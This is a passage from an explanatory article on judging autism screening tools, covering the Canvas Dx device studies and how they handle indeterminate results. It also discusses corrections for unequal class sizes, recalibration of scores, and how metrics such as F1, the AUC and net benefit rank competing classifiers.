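Whether the device meets a PPV target also depends on who takes the test. In the trial, 88% of positive results were correct for boys but only 60% for girls, below the 65% target, though just 20 girls had a positive result. If the device flagged the same shares of autistic and non-autistic children in a population where 1 in 31 is autistic, its PPV would be about 26%. That estimate is probably too low, because all 15 children it wrongly flagged had another developmental or behavioral condition, and such conditions are less common in the general population. Even so, a PPV of 80.8% among children who had already raised concern is weak evidence of how the device would perform as a screen.

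### Use in clinics

In later studies, a much smaller share of children received no answer. A 2023 revision of Canvas Dx's thresholds increased the number of definite answers without changing accuracy, according to *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses*, a study of a short autism questionnaire.

An analysis of the first 254 prescriptions found that 63% of children received an answer. *Digital Mental Health*, a review of FDA-authorized products, presents this as better performance than in the trial, but lists frequent indeterminate results as a limitation. Two of the analysis's four authors worked for Cognoa and a third had co-founded it. Among children who received an answer, sensitivity was 99.1% and specificity was 81.6%. The specialists who supplied the reference diagnoses judged the same questionnaires and videos that the device had used, without examining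 the children, so misleading information could have led both to the same wrong answer.

The answer rate was higher partly because 54.7% of these children were autistic, compared with 28.7% in the trial. In the trial, the device gave an answer for about half of the autistic children but fewer than a quarter of the others. At those rates, the change in prevalence alone would have raised the share of children who got an answer from 32% to 39%. The remaining rise to 63% could come from the new thresholds or from other differences between the two groups of children.

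*Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* (Sohl, Linstead and colleagues, 2025) studied the device in primary care in Missouri before the threshold revision. Cognoa sponsored the study and employed some of its authors. The device agreed with the clinician's diagnosis in all 42 children who received an answer, for a sensitivity and specificity of 100%. But it gave a negative result to only 2 of the 32 non-autistic children and no answer to the other 30, so the specificity is based on two children. The clinicians also saw the device's result before diagnosing the children.

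The newest study is *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (2026). Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, who are affiliated with a hospital and a university, followed 28 children at a specialist clinic in Washington, DC. The specialists again knew the device's result. One clinician said the device had confirmed their impressions but did not necessarily change their decisions, and that it might be more useful to less specialized colleagues.

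The table puts the four studies side by side. Its last two columns count every child, with or without an answer.

| Study | Share autistic | No answer | Sensitivity among answered | Specificity among answered | Autistic children with a positive result | Non-autistic children with a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial (425 children) | 29% | 68% | 63/64 (98%) | 56/71 (79%) | 63/122 (52%) | 56/303 (18%) |
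| Missouri (80) | 60% | 48% | 40/40 (100%) | 2/2 (100%) | 40/48 (83%) | 2/32 (6%) |
| First prescriptions (254) | 55% | 37% | 110/111 (99%) | 40/49 (82%) | 110/139 (79%) | 40/115 (35%) |
| Washington (28) | 68% | 21% | 16/17 (94%) | 4/5 (80%) | 16/19 (84%) | 4/9 (44%) |

In every study, the device was better at confirming autism than at ruling it out. At most 44% of non-autistic children received a negative result, so most either still needed another assessment or received a false positive.

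In the analysis of the 254 prescriptions, 10 of the 160 answers given at the thresholds in use were wrong. A narrower indeterminate range would have produced 45 more answers, 29 right and 16 wrong, including 3 more missed children. A wider range could have eliminated every mistake in this sample, but only about a fifth of the children would have received an answer.

According to Resnik and colleagues, newer versions of the device also label each indeterminate result with a low, moderate or high likelihood of autism. In Cognoa's development data, 5%, 25% and 35% of the children in these three bands were autistic. Among the first 254 prescriptions, the shares were higher, at about 13%, 33% and 56%, so even a "low" result meant about a one in eight chance of autism.

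In April 2025 the FDA cleared a plan that allows Cognoa to change Canvas Dx's thresholds, retrain its model on new data and add questions without applying again each time. The FDA's letter and Cognoa's summary appear in Innolitics' online database of device records, under *Canvas Dx*. According to the plan, threshold changes are meant to give more children an answer while maintaining or improving the PPV and NPV. Cognoa must evaluate each change, but the clearance involved no new clinical testing. Published results for the device therefore need a date and a version, since later thresholds may change how many children get an answer and how accurate those answers are.

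### What happens to the withheld answers

*Abstention and Threshold Identification for Uncertainty Management in Clinical Decision Tools* (Ko, Kline and colleagues, 2025) tested the two-threshold design on an existing model that classifies children from human ratings of their behavior in videos. The US National Institutes of Health and Stanford University funded the work, and the senior author, Dennis Wall, co-founded Cognoa. The data covered 1,031 children, 588 of them autistic. For each limit on the share of videos the model could leave unanswered, a computer search tried millions of threshold pairs and picked the one with the highest Youden's J.

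With up to 30% of videos unanswered, sensitivity among the rest rose from 66.5% to 74.5% and specificity from 71.3% to 78.8%. Ko and colleagues consider this a promising balance for clinical use. The published percentages make it possible to work out approximate counts for all the children:

| | Single threshold of 0.5 | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic children with a positive result (of 588) | 391 | 306 |
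| Non-autistic children with a negative result (of 443) | 316 | 245 |
| Wrong answers | 324 | 171 |
| No answer | 0 | 309 |

The second threshold removed 153 wrong answers and 156 right ones, so the model had been right about half the time in the range where the tool now gives no answer. Withholding those answers was therefore sensible. But although the reported sensitivity rose by eight points, the share of autistic children with a positive result fell from 66.5% to 52%.

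Ko and colleagues trained the model on other records, but they chose the thresholds and measured the results on the same 1,031 children, which they acknowledge may make the results look too good. The bias may be small, because they had only two numbers to choose and a fairly large sample. The balance between sensitivity and specificity was unstable, though. When the limit on unanswered videos rose from 20% to 40%, sensitivity rose from 69.9% to 85.9% and specificity fell from 78.3% to 70.5%, slightly below its level with no abstention. A clinic that wanted a particular sensitivity would have to set that requirement itself and check on new children that the tool meets it.

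### Reporting the children without an answer

A fair report on such a tool gives its sensitivity among children who received an answer, the share of all autistic children who received a positive result, and the share of children who received no answer. It also gives specificity among children who received an answer and the share of all non-autistic children who received a negative result. In the Missouri study, specificity was 100% among children who received an answer, but 2 of 32 non-autistic children received a negative result.

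The US rules for this type of device require the labeling to include sensitivity, specificity, PPV and NPV, and to explain how the manufacturer chose the cut-offs. The rules do not list the share of indeterminate results among the required measures, although Cognoa's summary includes it. Resnik and colleagues caution that the device's accuracy has to be read together with how often it gives no answer.

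A report should also state how many of the unanswered children were autistic and what happened to them next. In the trial, 20% of the unanswered children were autistic, compared with 29% of all the children, so an indeterminate result was only slightly reassuring. If a clinic fully assesses all these children, it can calculate the sensitivity of the whole pathway by counting the autistic children it finds along with those the device flagged. If some are never assessed, only the autistic children whom the clinic diagnoses should count as found.

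## Training a model on unequal groups

Many developers try to raise sensitivity during training, by changing how the model learns from data in which few children are autistic. These techniques find more autistic children at the default threshold of 0.5, but training a model without them and then lowering the threshold usually has much the same effect. Most of the techniques also inflate the scores, so a child with a score of 0.5 may have only a 3% chance of being autistic.

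### Why the default setting misses the smaller group

Training adjusts a model to minimize a number called the loss, averaged over all children. For a model that returns probabilities, the usual loss for one child is −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. When the model gives a child a 0.1 probability of being autistic, the loss is 2.3 if the child is autistic and 0.1 if not. At a prevalence of 1 in 31, non-autistic children contribute 30 of every 31 terms in the average.

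In the invented group of 3,100 children, 200 scored 0.10, and 20 of those were autistic. Suppose that all 200 gave identical answers, so that the model has to give them the same score, p. Their total loss is:

20 × [−ln(p)] + 180 × [−ln(1 − p)]

The training loss for these 200 children is lowest at p = 20/200 = 0.10, the share who are autistic. The 20 autistic children do affect this prediction, which is three times the average risk. They go unflagged only because 0.10 is below the 0.5 threshold.

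When a condition is rare, few people have a risk above 0.5, so a model that uses 0.5 as its threshold may flag almost nobody. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues simulated this with logistic regression, which adds up weighted answers and converts the total into a probability. When 1% of people had the condition, the median sensitivity at this threshold was 0% and the median specificity was 100%.

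*Horses or Zebras?* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, argues that a model should behave this way, just as doctors learn to expect common illnesses before rare ones. The post gives two reasons to override the model. The condition may be more common where the model will be used than in the training data, or a missed case may be worse than a false alarm. The second reason usually applies to screening, and it is a judgment about which error is worse, not a defect in the data.

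### Weights, copies and synthetic children

The most direct remedy is a class weight, which multiplies the loss for every child in one group. With 3,000 non-autistic and 100 autistic children, a weight of 30 on each autistic child gives the two groups equal total weight in the loss. For the 200 children above, the first term of the loss becomes 600 × [−ln(p)], and the best score rises from 0.10 to 600/780, or 0.77.

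Random oversampling reaches nearly the same result by copying records. The developer draws autistic children's records at random, with repeats, until each group has 3,000, so each autistic child appears about 30 times. *Horses or Zebras?* points out that two copies of a record affect the fitted model exactly as one record with a weight of two does. The copies add no information about autism, and a flexible model may memorize the few children whose records are repeated so often.

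Random undersampling keeps the 100 autistic children and a random 100 of the others. Training is faster, which matters with millions of records, but the developer discards the data from the remaining 2,900 children. In one of the simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, undersampling left about 25 people in each group to fit a model with 24 predictors, and ordinary logistic regression often failed to reach a stable solution.

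SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, adds synthetic records to the smaller group. For each autistic child, it finds the most similar autistic children in the data, usually five, and creates a record somewhere between the child and one of these neighbors. Suppose one child says 8 words and walked at 14 months, and a neighbor says 20 words and walked at 18 months. If SMOTE randomly picks a point a quarter of the way from the child to the neighbor, the synthetic child says 11 words and walked at 15 months. The method suits measurements better than questionnaires, because a value a quarter of the way from "no" to "yes" is not a valid answer. Developers have to round such values or use a variant of SMOTE designed for questionnaire data.

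Balanced ensembles are designed to use more of the data that undersampling discards. Balanced bagging draws several balanced samples, each with a different random selection of non-autistic children, trains a model on each and averages the models' scores. A balanced random forest does this with decision trees. RUSBoost trains its models in sequence, giving more weight to the cases that earlier models got wrong, and undersamples the larger group at every step.

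### Elkan's theorem

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) worked out how rebalancing relates to the threshold. Suppose a learning method uses a threshold of 0.5, but the costs call for a threshold of t. The developer can get the desired decisions by multiplying the number of non-autistic children in the training data by:

t / (1 − t)

With the cost-based threshold from earlier, the fraction of non-autistic children to keep in the training data is 1 divided by the cost ratio. A service that considers a missed child 10 times as bad as a false alarm could keep a tenth of them, or give each autistic child a weight of 10. It could also leave the data unchanged and flag every child with a score of at least 1/11.

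The reason lies in Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds, the probability of autism divided by the probability of no autism. A child's odds are the odds for the whole group multiplied by a factor that depends on how much more common the child's answers are among autistic than among non-autistic children. Removing non-autistic children at random changes the group's odds but leaves that factor alone. Balancing the invented group therefore multiplies every child's odds by 30:

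| Original score | Score after balancing | Autistic children | Non-autistic children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.98 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.40 | 0.95 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.20 | 0.88 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.10 | 0.77 | 20 | 180 |
| 0.04 | 0.56 | 15 | 360 |
| 0.002 | 0.06 | 5 | 2,340 |

At a threshold of 0.5, sensitivity rises from 20% to 95%, and false alarms rise from 10 to 660. The model still ranks the children in the same order, so the AUC remains 0.92 despite the higher sensitivity. Lowering the threshold on the original scores to 0.04 flags the same children.

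A developer who makes the groups equal in size and keeps the threshold at 0.5 is also implicitly treating a missed child as 30 times as bad as a false alarm, because children without autism originally outnumbered those with autism by 30 to 1. As with Youden's J, this ratio depends on the dataset.

Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues (2013) prove in *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* that, under mild conditions, choosing a threshold from the data and training with a balanced loss both approach the best possible average of sensitivity and specificity as the amount of data grows. This result also supports the equivalence of the two methods.

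Real models can depart from the theorem. A model too simple to fit both groups well has to compromise, and weighting the groups changes that compromise. Decision trees are a clearer exception. They are often pruned by removing branches that seem not to improve accuracy, and Elkan notes that when one group is rare, this standard method often removes every branch. The tree then gives every child the same score, so no threshold can separate them. Balancing the data can prevent this. Leaving the tree unpruned and smoothing its probabilities can too, and several experiments that Elkan cites support this second approach. Elkan's general advice is to train on the data as they are and apply the costs afterward.

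### Turning inflated scores back into probabilities

If the model's scores are right for the training mix, one multiplication makes them right for the clinic:

corrected odds = score odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π(train) / (1 − π(train))]

Here π(train) is the share of autistic children in the training data after any weighting or resampling. With balanced training data, the training odds are 1, and a score of 0.5 also has odds of 1. At a prevalence of 1 in 31, the true odds are 1/30, so the corrected odds for that score are 1/30, which is a probability of 1/31, or about 3%. A score of 0.9 becomes 23%. A child needs a score of almost 0.97 before autism is more likely than not.

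The same formula applies when a developer recruited unequal numbers of autistic and non-autistic children and didn't resample them. If a third of the children in a study were autistic, a score of 0.5 corresponds to about a 6% chance of autism at a prevalence of 1 in 31. But the correction assumes that the autistic and non-autistic children in the study resemble those in the clinic. If the study's comparison group had no developmental problems, the formula can't account for the language delays and other conditions that clinicians will see.

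This correction also passes on any errors in the original scores. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) therefore examine methods that learn the correction from data with the natural mix of cases, in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*. Platt scaling, the most common, fits a logistic regression to the model's scores. Phelps and colleagues prove that it can't correct a model that is perfect for its undersampled data, because the correction needed is a simple shift in log-odds and Platt scaling uses the raw score. Using the log-odds of the score instead solves that problem, and they recommend a more flexible curve for models with other errors.

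Models trained with SMOTE need recalibration on held-out data. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) applied the formula that corrects for changed group sizes to these models, and the average gap between predicted and observed rates rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Recalibration on held-out data reduced the gap to 0.026. Liu hypothesizes that synthetic cases change what the smaller group looks like as well as its size, and the formula corrects only for size.

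### Evidence from clinical prediction

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested whether lowering the threshold has the same effect as resampling, using data on 3,369 premenopausal women who had an operation for an ovarian or nearby tumor. About 20% of the women had cancer. They trained on four fifths of the women and tested on the rest. With no correction and a threshold of 0.5, logistic regression had a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity of 96%. Lowering the threshold to the share of cancers in the training data, or keeping it at 0.5 after any of three resampling methods, gave sensitivities between 69% and 75% and specificities between 74% and 78%. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 throughout.

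The resampled models overestimated the odds of cancer by a factor of about 4, close to the 4.2 that the formula predicts. In the simulations with a 1% event rate, the factor was at least 90, compared with a predicted 99. Such scores would do harm if a doctor quoted them to a family, or if a clinic applied a threshold set by weighing missed cases against false alarms. In the cancer example, a clinic that used the inflated scores with a threshold of 0.3 or more would have done worse than if it had referred nobody.

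Logistic regression is an easy case for the theory, so later studies used more flexible models. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, simulated 18 situations with six methods, including random forests and two balanced ensembles. Models trained without an imbalance correction were always calibrated at least as well as the corrected ones, and recalibrating the corrected models did not always fix their poor calibration.

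*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested resampling on ten real clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with outcomes such as diabetes, sepsis deaths and heart disease. The median change in AUC was −0.002 with oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE, and calibration generally got worse. The one notable gain was in predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised a random forest's AUC from 0.88 to 0.91. But the model's probabilities became much less accurate, and a measure that focuses on how many flagged cases are real fell from 0.22 to 0.19.

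Correcting for unequal groups sometimes harms calibration only slightly. Across Liu's five datasets, none of them about autism, the average calibration gap for tree-based models was 0.052 without correction, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.064 with oversampling. Undersampling raised it to 0.186. In the most unequal dataset, which had 70 common cases for each rare one, undersampling raised the gap from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the tiny training set of about 50 cases, because a control model trained on an equally small sample did just as badly. But the control's sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a small sample from the effect of equal groups. A weak model trained on equal groups would score most cases near 0.5, which is enough to produce a gap of that size when only 1.4% of cases are positive.

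The strongest result in favor of these methods comes from screening newborns for an underactive thyroid. In *Enhancing TSH-based congenital hypothyroidism screening using machine learning and resampling algorithms*, De Furia, Branco and Henderson (2025) compared 576 models on the records of 616,910 infants in Ontario, about 1 in 1,800 of whom had the condition. The best was a RUSBoost model that also used slightly altered copies of rare cases. Its PPV was 16.8%, compared with 10% for the first step of the current blood test, and it found every case that the current program finds.

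That gain is useful for a program that can't accept missed cases, but it shows the benefit of the whole model over a fixed cut-off, not the benefit of resampling. The current cut-off for the hormone is 14 units, and every affected infant in the data had a level above 15. Raising the cut-off to 15 would also have removed any false alarms between 14 and 15 without missing any affected infants in this dataset.

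There is less evidence from autism data. Abdelhamid, Thind and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Autistic Traits in Toddlers Using a Data-Driven Approach with DSM-5 Mapping*, describe a 2020 experiment that used naive Bayes, a simple method that models each group separately. The data were records from a screening app, 975 without autistic traits and 25 with them. SMOTE gave the best ROC result and undersampling the worst. Elkan's analysis suggests why undersampling was unlikely to help. With naive Bayes, changing the group sizes alters only the estimated base rate, while discarding records makes the model of the larger group less reliable. SMOTE may have helped by smoothing the model of the smaller group, but with only 25 real cases, its advantage could also be due to chance.

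Andersen and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to very small, very unequal datasets, which many autism studies use. For a large screening dataset, the evidence favors training on the original data, checking calibration and then setting the threshold. For a small one, a developer who wants to try balancing should compare the balanced model with an unbalanced one at a lower threshold.

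### Twelve autistic children and a speech model

A small speech study reports a large gain from balancing but does not include that comparison. *Trustworthy Speech-Based Autism Screening under Class Imbalance with Uncertainty-Aware HuBERT Ensembles* (Ghennani, Benazzouz and Mauclair, 2026) used recordings of children telling a story from a picture book. The researchers adapted HuBERT, a model already trained on large amounts of speech, to distinguish 12 autistic children from typically developing ones. In each round, they held out all of one child's recordings, trained on the other children's, and averaged the model's scores for the held-out recordings.

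They then added three techniques one at a time. The first was balanced bagging, and the second was averaging three models trained on different balanced samples. The third was Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of each model and averages repeated predictions. The counts below come from the published rates.

| Version | Autistic children found (of 12) | Others wrongly flagged (of 63) | Specificity | AUC | Equal error rate |
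|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7 | 1 | 98.4% | 0.97 | 8.3% |
| Balanced bagging | 11 | 2 | 96.8% | 0.99 | 4.8% |
| With averaging of three models | 10 | 1 | 98.4% | 0.93 | 8.3% |
| Full method | 11 | 1 | 98.4% | 0.96 | 8.3% |

The paper reports 70 typically developing children, but all its specificities and predictive values fit 63. It doesn't explain what happened to the other seven.

Balanced bagging raised sensitivity from 58% to 92%, detecting four more autistic children, and added one false alarm. But the baseline already ranked the children well, with an AUC of 0.97 and an equal error rate of 8.3%. At the threshold that gives this equal error rate, the baseline misses 8.3% of the autistic children (one of 12) and wrongly flags about the same share of the others (about five of 63).

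A lower threshold would therefore probably have let the baseline find 11 autistic children too, with about three more false alarms than balanced bagging. This is an inference from the published rates, because Ghennani and colleagues report the baseline at only one threshold. If it is right, most of the gain in sensitivity came from shifting the scores, and balancing may also have prevented a few false alarms.

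The AUCs don't show clearly whether balancing improved the ranking. Of the 756 possible pairs of one autistic and one typically developing child, the baseline put about 20 in the wrong order, compared with 9 for balanced bagging and 28 for the full method. With only 12 autistic children, one child with an unusually low score can account for most of a difference this size.

The task was also easier than real screening because the comparison left out the speech database's 13 children with a language impairment and 10 with a milder diagnosis that is now part of the autism spectrum.

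### Copies that end up in the test set

Resampling before dividing the data into training and test sets can make a model look far better than it is. Suppose a developer copies the records of the 100 autistic children in the invented group until there are 3,000, then sets aside a random fifth of all the records for testing. Each autistic child has about 30 identical records, so almost every one of these records in the test set also appears in the training set. A model that has only memorized those children will recognize nearly all of them in the test.

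The error mainly inflates sensitivity. Each non-autistic child appears only once, so memorizing the training data does not help with the non-autistic children in the test set. SMOTE causes a similar leak, because a synthetic record in the training set may closely resemble a real child in the test set whose data was used to create it.

Undersampling before the training-test split doesn't duplicate any records, but it leaves a test set in which half the children are autistic. The example tool would have a PPV of 89% on that test set, compared with 21% at a prevalence of 1 in 31.

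The safe order is to divide the children first and resample only the training set, as Ghennani, Andersen and Liu all did. With cross-validation, the developer has to repeat the resampling within each training set. A reader can often detect resampling done before the split by checking whether the test set contains more autistic children than the researchers recruited.

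## Which number should rank competing classifiers

A developer choosing among trained models may find that two reasonable measures rank them in opposite orders. Ko and colleagues compared four models before testing withheld answers on one of them. Each model is a logistic regression that uses 5, 6, 9 or 10 ratings of a child's behavior in a video, and its name includes that number. All four used a threshold of 0.5 on the same 1,031 children, 57% of whom were autistic.

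| Model | Autistic children found (of 588) | Others correctly unflagged (of 443) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR5 | 330 | 310 | 56.1% | 70.0% | 62.1% |
| LR6 | 391 | 316 | 66.5% | 71.3% | 68.6% |
| LR9 | 484 | 257 | 82.3% | 58.0% | 71.9% |
| LR10 | 380 | 310 | 64.6% | 70.0% | 66.9% |

At this threshold, LR6 has higher sensitivity and specificity than LR5 and LR10, so it is the better choice whatever the prevalence and however missed cases are weighed against false alarms. LR9 is harder to rank against LR6 because it found 93 more autistic children but also wrongly flagged 59 more non-autistic children.

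LR9 had the highest accuracy and the highest sensitivity, but Ko and colleagues chose LR6 for their later tests. LR6's sensitivity and specificity were the closest to equal, which they thought would leave more room to study the effect of withholding answers. That choice makes sense for their experiment, but a clinic has no particular reason to want the two figures to be equal.

### How prevalence reverses the ranking

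At a prevalence of 1 in 31, LR6 would be 71% accurate and LR9 59%. Specificity would have a weight of about 97% in overall accuracy, compared with 43% in these videos. LR9 is more accurate only when prevalence is above about 46%. Prevalence is 57% in these videos but will be far below 46% in any screening program.

Among 3,100 children, 100 of them autistic, LR9 would find about 16 more autistic children than LR6 but raise about 400 more false alarms. By the break-even rule, LR9 is the better choice only if a missed child is at least 25 times as bad as a false alarm. A service that considers a missed child 5 times as bad should prefer LR9 only where more than about 14% of the children are autistic. In Philadelphia, roughly that share (14.6%) of toddlers who had screened positive on the M-CHAT/F were autistic, so LR9, the more sensitive model, might suit a second screening step better than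 a first.

The service can also use neither model. At a prevalence of 1 in 31, LR6 breaks even with no screening at a cost ratio of 13, and LR9 does so at 15. With both thresholds at 0.5, a service should therefore use neither model if its ratio is below 13, LR6 if it is between 13 and 25, and LR9 if it is above 25.

These figures assume that the specificities would hold in the general population. The specificities might be higher there, since 38% of the non-autistic children in the videos had another developmental condition. But Ko and colleagues included videos from parents and YouTube only if a clinician who watched them agreed with the reported diagnosis, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

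### Comparing models at the same sensitivity

A difference between two models at a threshold of 0.5 may reflect only the threshold, as it often does when one was trained on rebalanced data. The threshold also seems to explain most of the gap between LR9 and LR6. Ko and colleagues report LR9 only at 0.5, but readers can work out how LR6 performs at other thresholds from their tests of withheld answers.

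| Model and threshold | Autistic children found (of 588) | Others correctly unflagged (of 443) |
|---|---|---|
| LR6 at 0.50 | 391 | 316 |
| LR6 at 0.32 | about 474 | about 258 |
| LR9 at 0.50 | 484 | 257 |

With LR6's threshold at 0.32, the two models have almost the same specificity, and LR9's lead in autistic children detected shrinks from 93 to about 10. Choosing LR9 over LR6 at the default threshold therefore mostly amounts to choosing a lower threshold. The reversal in ranking at 46% prevalence also comes mostly from the difference between two operating points, and a clinic could set either model to either one.

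Comparing models at the same specificity can change which one looks more sensitive. *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* tests two models on 252 Polish toddlers, one built with data from New Zealand and the other with data from Saudi Arabia. Each uses four questions from the Q-CHAT-10, a ten-question checklist for toddlers. At a threshold of 0.5, the New Zealand model has a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 80%, while the Saudi model has 74% and 85%. Lowering the Saudi model's threshold to 0.3 brings its specificity to 80% and raises its sensitivity to 84%. The Saudi model's five-point lead amounts to about seven toddlers and could be chance, but the New Zealand model no longer looks more sensitive.

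If two models have the same sensitivity, the one with higher specificity has the lower expected loss at every prevalence and for every relative weighting of missed cases and false alarms. People who disagree about how bad it is to miss a child can therefore still agree on which model is better. De Furia and colleagues ranked their newborn thyroid models this way. Only 81 of the 576 caught every affected infant, and the researchers sorted those 81 by PPV. Most had a PPV of 10% or less, about the same as the first step of the existing test.

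Researchers must still choose the sensitivity at which to compare classifiers. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) object to fixed minimums such as a sensitivity of 90%. They see no basis for such a minimum in decision theory, because it can require very different thresholds depending on specificity and prevalence. Their objection applies less to a comparison at several levels of sensitivity, since the choice of level doesn't matter if one model is ahead at all of them.

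### The AUC

The AUC is the natural first measure of whether one model ranks children better than another. It covers all thresholds, so using it doesn't require deciding how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. It also doesn't change with prevalence, as long as the mix of children within the autistic and non-autistic groups stays the same.

Two models with the same AUC can suit different services. Suppose each model's ROC curve consists of two straight lines, which meet at a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95% for model A, and at 95% and 50% for model B. Both have an AUC of 0.725. Among 3,100 children, of whom 100 are autistic (a prevalence of 1 in 31), model A finds 50 autistic children and raises 150 false alarms at its meeting point, while model B finds 95 and raises 1,500 at its own. Model B therefore raises 30 more false alarms for each extra child it finds, so a service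 that considers a missed child less than 30 times as bad as a false alarm should choose model A.

Some researchers consider the AUC misleading when a condition is rare, because a model can have a high AUC and a low PPV. They prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV against sensitivity. Random scores give an area equal to the prevalence, so the same model gets a much lower value in a general population than in a research sample. Van Calster and colleagues reject this measure because it has no clear interpretation and does not directly count the people a model correctly leaves unflagged. In their view, the AUC measures ranking correctly and was never meant to show whether a model is worth using.

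### Balanced accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation

Other common scores combine the four outcome counts at one threshold into a single number:

- balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2
- F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)
- Fβ = (1 + β²) × TP / [(1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP]
- Matthews correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Balanced accuracy is the unweighted average recall described in an earlier section. F1 is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, so it is low if either one is. Fβ gives more weight to sensitivity when β is above 1, and F2 is the usual choice. The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between being flagged and being autistic. It is 1 for a perfect tool and 0 for one no better than chance.

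The table gives these scores for LR9 and LR6 at their 0.5 thresholds, with the higher score of each pair in bold.

| Score | LR9, 57% autistic | LR6, 57% autistic | LR9, 1 in 31 | LR6, 1 in 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | **0.719** | 0.686 | 0.588 | **0.712** |
| Balanced accuracy | **0.702** | 0.689 | **0.702** | 0.689 |
| F1 | **0.769** | 0.707 | 0.114 | **0.130** |
| F2 | **0.801** | 0.681 | 0.236 | **0.251** |
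| Matthews correlation | **0.418** | 0.375 | 0.144 | **0.146** |

LR9 ranks first on every score in the study sample, but only on balanced accuracy at a prevalence of 1 in 31, because each score gives a different relative weight to missed cases and false positives.

Balanced accuracy ranks models in the same order as Youden's J, so it weights a missed case (1 − π) / π times as heavily as a false alarm, where π is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1 in 31, this ratio is 30, which is above the 25 at which LR9 becomes the better choice. De Furia and colleagues tuned their winning model with a score that also ranks models in this order. Their data had about 1,800 unaffected infants for each affected one, so the score weighted a missed case about 1,800 times as heavily as a false alarm.

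F1 penalizes a missed autistic child more heavily, relative to a false alarm, when the model performs worse. Finding one more autistic child offsets 2/F1 − 1 additional false alarms, leaving F1 unchanged. That is 1.6 false alarms for a model with an F1 of 0.77 and about 14 for one with an F1 of 0.13. This difference is hard to justify, since the harm to a missed child is the same with either model.

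For Fβ, the exchange rate is (1 + β²)/Fβ − 1. Under F2 at a prevalence of 1 in 31, this is about 19 or 20 false alarms per additional child detected for these two models, below the 25 that LR9 needs. The score's name can also be misleading, since De Furia and colleagues print a formula for "F10" in which β² is 10, so β is about 3.2.

The Matthews correlation also has no fixed ratio between the weight of a missed case and that of a false alarm. For this pair of models, at a prevalence of 1 in 31, the ratio is effectively just under 25, which is why the two almost tie. Some statisticians recommend the Matthews correlation as the most complete summary of the four counts, but its weights may still be wrong for a particular clinic.

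### Net benefit

Net benefit requires the user to state the cost ratio. It takes the share of people whom the tool correctly flags and subtracts the false alarms after converting them into the same unit:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

N is the number of people tested, and t is the probability at which flagging becomes worthwhile. Since t = 1 / (1 + cost ratio), the factor t/(1 − t) equals 1 divided by the cost ratio.

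At a prevalence of 1 in 31, LR6 correctly flags 2.145% of all children and wrongly flags 27.74%. With a cost ratio of 20, its net benefit is 0.02145 − 0.2774/20 = 0.0076. Screening 1,000 children with LR6 is therefore worth as much as finding 7.6 autistic children with no false alarms. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero, so a tool with a negative net benefit does more harm than good.

Net benefit is the expected cost from the section on missed children and false alarms, reversed so that higher is better, so it ranks classifiers the same way as the break-even rule. The next table shows it per 1,000 children at a prevalence of 1 in 31. The column for LR6 at 0.93 uses counts derived from the tests of withheld answers, where LR6 flagged 31% of the autistic children and 6% of the others at that threshold.

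| Cost ratio | LR9 at 0.50 | LR6 at 0.50 | LR6 at 0.93 | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −14.1 | −6.3 | **4.2** | −64.5 |
| 20 | 6.2 | **7.6** | 7.1 | −16.1 |
| 30 | **13.0** | 12.2 | 8.1 | 0 |

At a ratio of 10, both models do net harm at a threshold of 0.5, but LR6 would be worth using at the much higher threshold. LR9 might be too, but its results at other thresholds are unpublished. Ranking the models fairly therefore requires setting each model's threshold to suit the ratio before comparing net benefits. A decision curve does this for a range of ratios by plotting net benefit against t.

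In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025), Van Calster and colleagues assess 32 measures on behalf of an international group of statisticians and include net benefit among the essential ones. They check whether each measure is "proper", which means that wrong probabilities cannot be expected to score better than the correct ones, and whether it measures either statistical performance or the value of decisions, without mixing the two. Seventeen measures meet both conditions, 14 meet one, and F1 meets neither.

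Accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation all fail the first condition at most thresholds a clinic would use. Van Calster and colleagues show the consequence with a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumor is malignant. They tested it on 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, at a threshold of 10%. Using that threshold means counting a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary major operation. The model's probabilities were too low in this group, so the researchers recalibrated it and repeated the measurements.

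| Measure | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.4% | 98.4% |
| Specificity | 64.3% | 41.5% |
| Accuracy | 79.4% | 69.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.9% | 70.0% |
| F1 | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.625 | 0.480 |
| AUC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

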